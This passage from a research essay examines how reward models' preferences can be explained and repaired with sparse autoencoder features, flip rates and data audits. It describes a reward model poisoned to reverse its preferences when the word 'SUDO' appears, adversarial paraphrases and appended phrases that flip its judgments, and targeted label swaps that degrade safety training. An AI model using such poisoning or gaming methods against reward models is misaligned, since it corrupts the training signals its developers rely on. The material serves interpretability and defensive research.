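| v1 and v2 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| v1 and pythia | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| v2 and pythia | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In the first column, where edits worsened the chosen responses in the harmless dataset, v2's ranking was very different from those of the other two models. v2 was most sensitive to harmlessness, avoiding an answer, sensitivity and neutrality. Only v2 had trained on the harmless dataset, so the method recovered a known fact about it. But the difference did not appear when edits improved the rejected responses, where v2's ranking was closer to pythia's than v1's was.

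The two directions also often give different rankings within a single reward model. The correlation between a model's ranking for worsened responses and its ranking for improved ones was between 0.03 and 0.49. A reward model may therefore have no single level of sensitivity to an attribute such as clarity. Making a good response unclear might make it lose the comparison, even if making a bad response clearer would rarely make it win.

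### What a flip rate can't tell us

A flip rate depends on both the size of an edit's effect and how close the two original scores were. If an edit lowers every chosen response's score by 1.0, the flip rate is 100% in a dataset where the chosen responses lead by 0.5 and 0% in one where they lead by 2.0. Jiang and colleagues found that pythia was much more sensitive than the other models to every attribute when they improved rejected responses in HelpSteer2. Perhaps its original scores for the two responses were just closer together.

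Flip rates also lose some information about direction. If making a response ruder raises its score instead of lowering it, the preference doesn't flip, so the case counts the same as one in which rudeness had no effect. Jiang and colleagues mention this limitation, and they noticed several such reversals only by reading individual cases.

The attribute names also describe the edits only loosely. GPT-4o is instructed to change one attribute, but also to make the edited response worse (or better) overall than the other response, so an edit for "helpfulness" may remove information, change the tone and introduce a mistake. And because someone has to list the attributes in advance, the analysis can't find a principle outside the list, such as a preference for the word "goblin".

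He and colleagues dropped the fixed list and trained a language model to propose specific behaviors in its own words. They rewarded it for proposals that passed their test of both adding and removing the behavior. After training, 38% to 48% of the proposals passed, compared with 35% to 38% for untrained GPT-4o and 19% to 23% for the method of Jiang and colleagues. The language model sees which response scored higher before it writes a proposal, so each proposal starts as an explanation of one known result and must be tested on other prompts before it can count as a general principle.

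### From one example to 110

One reversal that Jiang and colleagues found shows why this further testing matters. A user had asked about betting on dog fights, and the preferred response avoided the question. An edit meant to make that response less appropriate added "the hell", and v2 scored the ruder version higher. So did Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, a much stronger reward model whose developers had tried to reduce its biases.

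To test whether both models reward disrespect, Jiang and colleagues collected 110 comparisons between a response containing a question like "What do you mean?" and an edited version that added "the hell". The table shows how often each reward model preferred the rude version.

| Reward model | Rude version preferred |
|---|---|
| pythia | 75% |
| v2 | 56% |
| v1 | 51% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 30% |
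| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 15% |

The dog fight case was an exception for the OffsetBias model, which preferred the polite version 70% of the time. For v2, 56% of 110 cases is too close to half to support a rule in either direction. Only pythia tends to reward the phrase, but a quarter of its cases are exceptions.

The result of this small experiment is closer to a general principle than the flip rates are. It includes a precise condition, a narrow range of prompts, the direction of the effect and the number of exceptions. It lacks only the size of the effect and an account of what the exceptions have in common.

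### Sparse features as candidate principles

In SARM, each feature's weight is the same for every response, so its direction and size are general. The condition under which a feature activates is also exact, but checking it requires running half of a language model, so in practice we rely on the feature's name.

Grouping features by name can support broader claims. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, left a language model unchanged and trained a small adapter on preference data. The adapter could only strengthen or weaken SAE features at one layer. They sorted the features into groups by name, including one for style and formatting and one for concepts such as honesty and safety, and switched off the adapter's changes to each group.

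In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, switching off the group of style features raised the training loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while switching off the honesty and safety group raised it only to 2.63. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much. In a 9-billion-parameter model, it mattered nearly 6 times as much. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that preference training uses style as a stand-in for quality.

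This is a global claim with a direction and a size, but the size isn't stable. In the larger model, switching off the two groups separately raised the loss by 0.75 and 0.21, while switching off both raised it by 1.64. The groups evidently compensate for each other to some extent, so each group's measured effect depends on whether the other is switched on. The adapter may also have learned something different from what ordinary preference training teaches. It reduced the larger model's score on a school mathematics test from 76% to zero, while ordinary training raised it slightly.

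### The exceptions to the web address rule

The web address feature in Riggs and Brinkmann's reward model seems to suggest a general principle that web addresses lower the score. In the comments on *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a reader looked for the feature's origin by counting strings in the HH-RLHF training data.

| String | Only in the rejected response | Only in the chosen response |
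|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 940 pairs | 199 pairs |
| "I don't know" | 230 pairs | 165 pairs |

The response with the address lost in 83% of the pairs in the first group. If a reward model scored the responses in each group on this difference alone, the penalty that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss would be ln(940/199), or about 1.55 points, for an address. For "I don't know" it would be ln(230/165), or only 0.33.

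Removing the "I don't know" feature raised one response's score by 1.23, nearly four times as much as the counts would justify. Riggs chose the texts where the feature mattered most, so the effect is probably not typical. The reward model may also have learned from related phrases that the counts leave out. Still, the example shows that we can't infer the size of a model's preference from frequencies in its training data.

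The reader was more interested in the exceptions, the 199 pairs in which raters preferred the response with the address. A simple penalty pushes the score in the wrong direction on these pairs. The reader suggested several ways the reward model might handle them, and each would make a different principle true.

| Possible explanation | Does the model rank the pair correctly? | What we would see in the features |
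|---|---|---|
| It never learned the exceptions | No | The address feature is active and decides the result |
| Something else outweighs the penalty | Yes | The address feature is active, but others push harder the other way |
| The penalty has a narrower condition | Yes | The address feature is weak or inactive |
| The SAE lacks the relevant features | Yes | The reconstruction doesn't reproduce the correct ranking |

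If the first explanation is right, "addresses lower the score" describes the model well, though not what raters wanted. If the second is right, we would need to add "other things being equal" to the rule. If the third is right, the rule is wrong as stated, and we would need to find out which addresses the model penalizes. The reader thought the fourth was unlikely.

In reply, Riggs blamed the model's crude preferences partly on inconsistent training data, but he did not test the 199 pairs. The test would only require scoring the pairs, recording the strength of the address features, and ablating those features.

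### Patterns in the data and principles of the model

The string counts describe the training data, but a reward model may fail to learn a pattern in that data or apply it where it doesn't belong. It may also have preferences that don't come from the data, like those for "Love" and "Freedom" that Christian and colleagues traced to pretrained models. Even so, patterns in the data are a good source of hypotheses, and researchers can look for them before training a reward model.

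*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) automates this search with an SAE. The method converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers from a general-purpose text model, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. The SAE takes this difference as input, rather than a reward model's activations, and describes it with 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature's sign shows which response has more of the property it represents.

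A language model then names each feature after seeing five pairs in which it is strong. To check a name, another language model reads 300 new pairs and judges which response fits the name better. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with its strength. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed, though the average correlation was only 0.33. Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to the raters' choices:

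P(first response preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in length, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. Including ℓ keeps a feature from getting credit merely because it accompanies longer responses. The next table gives some results as percentage-point changes in the predicted win rate.

| Dataset | Property of the response | Change |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
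| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Many preferences reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes help on Reddit and LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, but hurt in HH-RLHF. A critical stance helps on Reddit and hurts in Community Alignment. Anyone who draws a principle from one of these datasets therefore has to specify which dataset it applies to. Developers often train on several datasets at once, and it isn't obvious what a reward model will learn from such conflicts.

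The sustainability result shows how a rule can mislead when it omits a condition. Three-quarters of the raters in Community Alignment placed themselves in the political center or on the left, so a general dislike of environmentalism seems an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the prompts. The rule "raters dislike irrelevant mentions of sustainability" fits the data much better, but a reward model could still learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

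An average can also hide disagreement among raters. In the Community Alignment dataset, most people preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% had the opposite preference. A reward model that gives a response the same score for every user can't represent both preferences.

These are correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that the properties caused the choices. They do have evidence that one pattern in the data, a dislike of refusals, becomes a general principle in a reward model trained on it. They trained a reward model on LMArena and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where it got 8.9% right, compared with 25% for guessing. When they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained again, accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no significant change on the other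 questions.

### Does a reward model have a short description?

One view is that a modest number of rules can describe most of what a reward model does, given enough cases and careful tests. An earlier version of the same work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that 5 to 10 plain-language concepts account for much of the preference signal in six datasets. The later version compares three ways of predicting raters' choices on held-out pairs. The figures are AUCs, except in the last column, which gives the features' improvement over chance as a share of the reward model's.

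| Dataset | Trained reward model | Full embedding | 32 features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |

The opposing view is that a learned score may have no short description. A reward model has billions of parameters, and nothing in its training favors rules that people can write down. The HH-RLHF row supports this view to some extent. However, about 70% of the gap in that row was already there with the full embedding, before the SAE reduced the embedding to 32 features. The embedding may lack the information that matters. If so, better inputs could still lead to a short description.

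Longer lists of the same kind don't seem to help. Predictions did not improve when Movva and colleagues increased the number of features from 32 to 128. On HH-RLHF, however, letting the effect of a response's properties depend on the prompt raised the embedding's AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. The lists may therefore be missing conditions, such as whether the user was right, more than additional properties.

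The 93% for LMArena compares how well the features and the reward model predict human choices. It doesn't measure how often the two agree with each other, because equally accurate predictors can make different mistakes. If each is right on 70% of pairs, they might agree on as few as 40%. To find out whether a reward model has a short description, we have to predict its own scores.

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, ran a test of this kind on a simple game in which an agent rescues people from a burning building. Each explanation showed two short sequences of actions from the same starting point, with the rewards that a learned reward function gave them. The researchers trained a small neural network on 800 of these explanations to predict the rewards for new sequences. Its predictions had a correlation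 of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, so they accounted for no more than 36% of the variation.

That is well short of a full description, even for a very simple world. But the study covered only one reward function, which often gave different rewards to situations that looked alike. The network's input was also limited to 46 hand-written measurements of the game, such as the average distance to an object, which may have left out something important.

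A good test for a language reward model would be to draw up a list of rules from one set of comparisons, then use the unchanged list to predict the score gaps in new comparisons, including pairs that differ by a single edit. Unlike a human judge, a reward model gives the same text the same score each time, so a complete list could in principle predict every gap. We would then repeat the test with longer lists. If 20 rules predicted nearly all the gaps and further rules added little, the first view would be right for that range of prompts. If accuracy rose slowly over hundreds of rules, or stopped improving well below 100%, the second view would be more plausible.

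The result would also depend on what counts as a rule. "Correct answers score higher" is short, but applying it to a hard mathematics problem requires solving the problem. Movva and colleagues avoided this difficulty by removing questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Anyone can check whether a response fits a rule about bold type or refusals, and short rules of this kind can probably describe how reward models judge style and refusals. For correctness, the best we can expect may be a short rule that only someone who knows the answer can use.

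## Using explanations to detect and correct wrong judgments

An explanation can be useful without covering everything a reward model does. If it is right about some of what produces the scores, it should help people detect or correct wrong judgments, so whether it helps in practice is a good test of the explanation.

A repair can work for reasons unrelated to the explanation. For example, Papadatos and Freedman's sycophancy penalty could have worked on a reward model whose scores did not depend on sycophancy. We therefore have to test whether the explanation does better than simpler methods, such as using the raw activations or reading the responses.

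### Judgments that flip when the wording changes

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* looks at pairs of responses that a reward model ranks correctly until someone changes the wording in a way that shouldn't matter. The researchers made such changes in three ways:

- **Paraphrases.** They used gradients to find the five tokens in each response that most affected the score gap, and had GPT-4o reword the text there without changing its meaning. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping when the preference flipped.
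- **Added phrases.** They appended a sentence such as "Warning: This response may be harmful or misleading" to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one.
- **A trigger.** They put the word "SUDO" into the prompt. This applies to only one of the four reward models they tested, which had deliberately corrupted training data that taught it to reverse its preferences when it sees the word.

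Fein and colleagues also tested the later Skywork model, Skywork-Llama-8B, on harmlessness data from HH-RLHF. Paraphrasing flipped 41% of its correct judgments, and added phrases flipped 36%. Not all of these flips are clearly mistakes, since a response that contains a warning against itself is arguably worse.

The researchers then trained a small neural network to distinguish the flipped pairs from the original ones. For each pair, they averaged the layer-12 activations over all the tokens in each response and gave the network the absolute difference between the two averages. They did this once with raw activations and once with the features of an SAE trained on the reward model. For paraphrases on Skywork-Llama-8B, the network was right 94.6% of the time with SAE features and 50.9% with raw activations, which is about chance. The other three reward models gave similar results on the same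 data.

### Why the raw activations did so badly

This gap is surprising because an SAE computes its features from the raw activations, so the features at any single token can't contain information that the activation lacks. But the SAE sets most features to zero before the averaging, and this nonlinear step can preserve information that averaging the raw activations would lose.

Suppose one response has two tokens with values of +2 and −2 along some direction, and another has two tokens with values of 0. Both average 0. A feature that keeps only positive values would be 2 and 0 on the first response, averaging 1, and would average 0 on the second.

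Taking the difference between the responses can also lose information. Suppose two responses average 5 and 2 along some direction, and GPT-4o's writing style adds 1 to both. The difference is 3 before and after the rewriting, so the detector misses the change. But a feature that is active only above 5 would go from 0 to 1 on the first response and stay at 0 on the second, so its difference would change from 0 to 1.

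An appendix to the paper reports tests of two more detectors on the poisoned reward model. One is a linear probe, and the other is a small network whose inputs are principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The table gives the accuracy of all four detectors.

| Input to the detector | Paraphrases | Added phrases | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, linear probe | 49.2 | 81.0 | 53.3 |
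| Principal components, small network | 48.6 | 71.1 | 34.5 |
| Raw activations, small network | 51.4 | 73.6 | 54.3 |
| SAE features, small network | 92.7 | 98.2 | 92.7 |

The results are consistent with subtraction hiding the change. GPT-4o rewrites both responses, and the trigger comes before both, so these changes may largely cancel. The raw activations perform at or near chance in both cases, but much better with added phrases, where one response gets a warning and the other an endorsement.

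The extra baselines don't establish the researchers' conclusion that the advantage is specific to the SAE's sparse features, because none of them applies a nonlinear step to each token before averaging. Principal components are linear functions of the activation, so averaging them loses the same information as averaging the activations. A better control would replace the trained SAE encoder with one that has random weights but the same nonlinear step. If the detector still reached 90%, the learned features would account for little of the advantage. Giving the raw-activation detector each response's average separately would also help, because the averages couldn't cancel.

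The train-test split may also have been flawed, since a detector shouldn't score as far below chance as the 34.5% in the table. One of Kirin's probes scored that poorly because near-copies with opposite labels were on different sides of the split. The same could have happened here, since each flipped pair has an unmodified twin and the paper describes the split only as random, with balanced labels. Separating twins would have made the task harder for every detector, and the raw activations might do better with a split that keeps twins together.

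### Does the detector recognize errors?

The detector learned from original pairs that the reward model judged correctly and GPT-4o-rewritten pairs that the reward model judged incorrectly. It could therefore succeed by recognizing GPT-4o's rewriting instead of errors in the reward model's judgment.

The researchers partly tested this by having Claude write the paraphrases instead. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%, so some of what the detector had learned was specific to GPT-4o. The AUC fell less, from 98.8 to 89.6, which means the detector still ranked most rewritten pairs above original ones, but its cutoff no longer separated them well. With raw activations, accuracy was only 53.5%. The SAE features contain a signal that carries over to another rewriter, but that signal could reflect machine rewriting in general.

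To settle this, we would need to test the detector on rewritten pairs that the reward model still judges correctly. These should be easy to get, because the paraphrasing failed to flip 59% of the judgments it was tried on. If the detector flags these pairs too, it detects paraphrases rather than errors.

If the detector identified wrong judgments, reversing every judgment it flagged would make about 95% of the judgments in the test set right. But if it detects rewriting instead, the same policy would reverse correct judgments whenever someone had paraphrased the responses.

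### Repairs and what they cost

The paper tests two ways of repairing scores with SAE features. One suppresses the 200 features whose average strength rises most when the wording changes. The other leaves the reward model alone and adds a learned correction to its score:

corrected score = r + v · z + c

where z is the list of the response's average feature strengths, rescaled to a standard range, and the weights v and the constant c come from training. The training rewards corrections that restore the right order in flipped pairs and penalizes any correction to ordinary ones. The next table gives the results for paraphrases on Skywork-Llama-8B. "Raw activations" means subtracting a multiple of the average shift that paraphrasing causes.

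| Repair | Flipped judgments restored | Ordinary judgments still correct | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Raw activations | 8.0 | 93.2 | 87.0 |
| Suppressing SAE features | 29.5 | 85.8 | 81.4 |
| Learned correction | 20.5 | 93.8 | 87.1 |

Both SAE methods beat the raw activations, but they leave most of the flipped judgments wrong. Suppressing features corrected 29.5% of the flipped judgments but broke 14.2% of the correct ones. Applying it to every pair would therefore do more good than harm only if more than about 32.5% of the pairs were flipped paraphrases. For the learned correction, the break-even point is 23%. Few datasets would contain that many flipped paraphrases.

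The drop on RewardBench 2 was also uneven. Accuracy on following precise instructions fell from 61.2% to 40.0%, while accuracy on safety rose slightly. As with the Qwen-based Skywork model, replacing the activations with reconstructions probably caused most of the drop. The learned correction avoids this problem because it never changes the activations.

To test whether the selected features were responsible for the repairs, an experiment in the paper's appendix suppresses 200 randomly chosen features in the poisoned model.

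| Flipped judgments restored | Paraphrases | Added phrases | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 selected features | 35.4 | 50.4 | 95.1 |
| 200 random features | 34.8 | 27.0 | 14.1 |

For paraphrases, the choice of features made no difference. The gap of 0.6 points is a single pair in a test set of about 158. Disturbing the activations in almost any way seems to restore about a third of these judgments, perhaps because the rewriting stopped as soon as the preference flipped, which left many score gaps very small. The paraphrase repairs on this model therefore don't support the explanation that particular "unstable features" cause the errors.

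The trigger result is much stronger. The selected features did nearly seven times as well as random ones, so they seem to carry the trigger's effect on the score. But selecting them required examples of prompts with and without the trigger. Anyone who has those examples already knows the trigger and could restore the judgments without an SAE by deleting the word "SUDO" from every prompt.

The learned correction also worked better with SAE features than with raw activations on the poisoned model. It restored 26.6% of paraphrased judgments with SAE features and 18.6% with raw activations. For added phrases, it restored 92.0% with SAE features and 74.9% with raw activations. These comparisons use the same kind of correction and training objective, so they are the best evidence in the paper that SAE features are practically useful. However, the advantage is far smaller than in detection, and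 it could come partly from the nonlinear step before averaging.

### Using features to choose training data

*SAFER* (2025, revised in 2026) uses features to alter the preference data instead of the scores. The researchers trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs concerned with safety, then trained an SAE on each model's activations. They added up each feature's strength over all chosen responses (h⁺) and over all rejected ones (h⁻), counting only the last token of each sentence, and computed a contrast score:

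s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C, the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. A positive s means the feature is more active in chosen responses. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest contrasts, positive or negative, for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that got the top rating.

Each preference pair gets a safety score based on these features. The score is high if, after adjusting for length, the chosen response has more of the positive features and fewer of the negative ones than the rejected response. The researchers swapped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs to damage a reward model's judgment of safety, and dropped the lowest-scoring pairs to improve it. They then trained a new reward model on each altered dataset and tested it on the safety and chat sections of RewardBench.

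The table gives results for the smaller model. "Score gap" means selecting pairs by the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses, and "GPT-4o-mini" means having that language model rate the pairs.

| How pairs were selected | Safety, 0.5% swapped | Safety, 5% swapped | Chat, 5% swapped | Safety, 4% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.0 |
| Score gap | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 | 92.8 |
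| GPT-4o-mini | 92.3 | 91.9 | 76.8 | 92.6 |
| *SAFER* | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 | 94.2 |

With unaltered data, the model scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on chat. Swapping about 500 labels selected using the features lowered its safety score by 9 points, while swapping 5% of the labels left its chat score intact. Selecting labels by score gap lowered the safety score less but also severely lowered the chat score. The larger model showed the same pattern.

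The improvements from dropping pairs are much less convincing. The best score, 94.2, is 1.9 points above the starting score, but randomly dropping between 2% and 10% of the pairs gave scores from 91.2 to 93.0. The larger model's best score was 96.5, up from 94.9.

Some of the dropped pairs may also have been good. One low-scoring pair looks like a labeling error, because the user asks how to use someone's personal information without getting caught and the chosen response helps. But in another, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere in a story", the chosen response gives writing advice, and the rejected one is a refusal that treats the request as being about poisoning living things. Dropping pairs like this removes examples that teach a reward model not to favor needless refusals.

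Selecting by score gap is also a weak comparison for targeted damage because it ignores the subject of the prompt, whereas GPT-4o picked the SAE features for their relevance to safety. Taking the largest score gaps among prompts about dangerous subjects would be fairer. A text search for pairs in which only the chosen response contains a refusal such as "I cannot" would also be worth trying, since many of the high-scoring examples in the paper fit this description.

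### Knowledge of the data or of the model?

These experiments show that the features identify pairs that teach a reward model about safety, but not why a reward model gave any particular score. The contrast score measures only how active a feature is in chosen and rejected responses, so a feature could rank first even if the reward model's score didn't depend on it. The researchers also didn't examine the features of the newly trained reward models in the final test.

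The label swap by Movva and colleagues had a similarly large effect on safety judgments, although it used features from a general-purpose text model, so selecting influential training data evidently doesn't require an explanation of a reward model.

*SAFER* includes one small experiment on how a feature affects individual scores. The researchers made feature 3389, which is associated with refusals and discouraging violence, five times as strong. The scores of chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs. If the effect were linear, the feature would normally contribute about 0.26 to the safety scores, because the change added four times its normal strength. This is some evidence that the score depends on the feature, but the experiment tested only one feature and did not compare it with a random one.

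The highest-ranked feature, number 1472, shows that the selection depends little on correct explanations. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its contrast score is +0.59, which implies it was at least 3.9 times as active in chosen responses as in rejected ones. The chosen responses in this dataset are the safer ones, so either the description or the sign is probably wrong.

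More likely, the feature responds to any discussion of harmful material, including refusals that describe what they are refusing. For example, "I can't write a story that demeans poor people" mentions discrimination without promoting it. Feature 11702 has the opposite mismatch. GPT-4o described it as emphasizing respect and the avoidance of harm, but it is among the features more active in rejected responses. One of its examples suggests why. A user asks for tips on a move in the video game *Dark Souls*, and the rejected response refuses because the move isn't "a safe or positive activity".

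The selection method still works because it takes each feature's sign from the data and uses GPT-4o only to judge whether the feature is relevant to safety. The researchers report that GPT-4o's ratings matched human annotators' ratings for over 80% of 500 features. However, the top rating covers both unsafe content and refusals, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the descriptions get the direction right. Someone who used the description of feature 1472 to explain a high score would conclude that the reward model favors harmful content.

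### Would reading the examples work as well?

A reader objected to Riggs and Brinkmann that reading and editing scored responses might reveal the same flaws without an SAE. This objection applies to all of these methods. The reader added that people who train reward models already work this way, and found the well-known preference for length by doing so. The reader asked again when Riggs's first reply didn't settle whether SAEs do better.

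Riggs argued that features reveal accidental changes in an edit. He also suggested starting from a response that scores too high and listing the features whose effects differ from those on an ordinary response. The list could suggest hypotheses that a reader would miss. But he expected little from using his current method to search a large dataset without a hypothesis, because it had not found all the features that affected the score.

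No published study appears to have tested whether SAE features help people find a reward model's flaws by giving them the same scored examples with and without the features and counting the flaws they find. The closest comparison is in *SAFER*, where the features did much better than GPT-4o-mini, but the task was to rank training pairs by safety, not to find flaws. GPT-4o-mini was also a small, cheap model, and its selections hurt chat performance far more than safety, so its ratings may not have measured safety well.

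He et al. had their trained explainer read 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, then tested the explainer's proposals with edits and identified six suspicious preferences. These include preferences for padding, restating the user's question, and polished language, such as "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" in place of "You can expect around 70% accuracy". They then had GPT-4o add such flaws to rejected responses and trained the reward models further on the results. As a control, they trained on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives scores on two benchmarks that test for biases.

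| Reward model | RewardHackBench: before | Ordinary data | Edited data | JudgeBiasBench: before | Ordinary data | Edited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

Ordinary data produced more than half of each gain on RewardHackBench, so the control was essential. On JudgeBiasBench, the edited data made a larger difference for the first two models but hardly any for Skywork. The explanations therefore led to useful repairs without anyone looking inside the reward models. However, He and colleagues did not compare their explainer with an SAE. They describe work by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) in which language models repeatedly propose and test possible biases, which is almost exactly an automated version of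 the reader's suggestion.

Fein and colleagues likewise found two new biases by scoring controlled sets of texts. The reward models were sensitive to the order of the answers and to how closely a response matched the style of particular language models. Removing a single direction reduced the first bias but not the second.

The best evidence for using a reward model's internals comes from Liu and colleagues, who edit the reward head with an encoder similar to an SAE. Their edits raised average accuracy on the hard version of RM-Bench by 8.3 points, while training the same reward models further on edited texts raised it by only 2.0. This suggests that internal edits can repair known biases better than retraining does. But the researchers chose the attributes in advance and used rewritten texts to train the encoder on each one, so the method doesn't discover flaws. Their main comparison also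 leaves out the simpler edit that Fein and colleagues used.

To test fairly whether SAE features help people discover flaws, researchers could plant several flaws in reward models by altering their training data. Two groups would get the same scored responses, the same amount of time and the same budget for scoring edited responses, but only one group would see the SAE features. People would probably find a preference for bold type just as quickly without the features. The features might help more with flaws that are hard to notice, such as the reaction to punctuation after repeated text that Riggs found while searching for something else.
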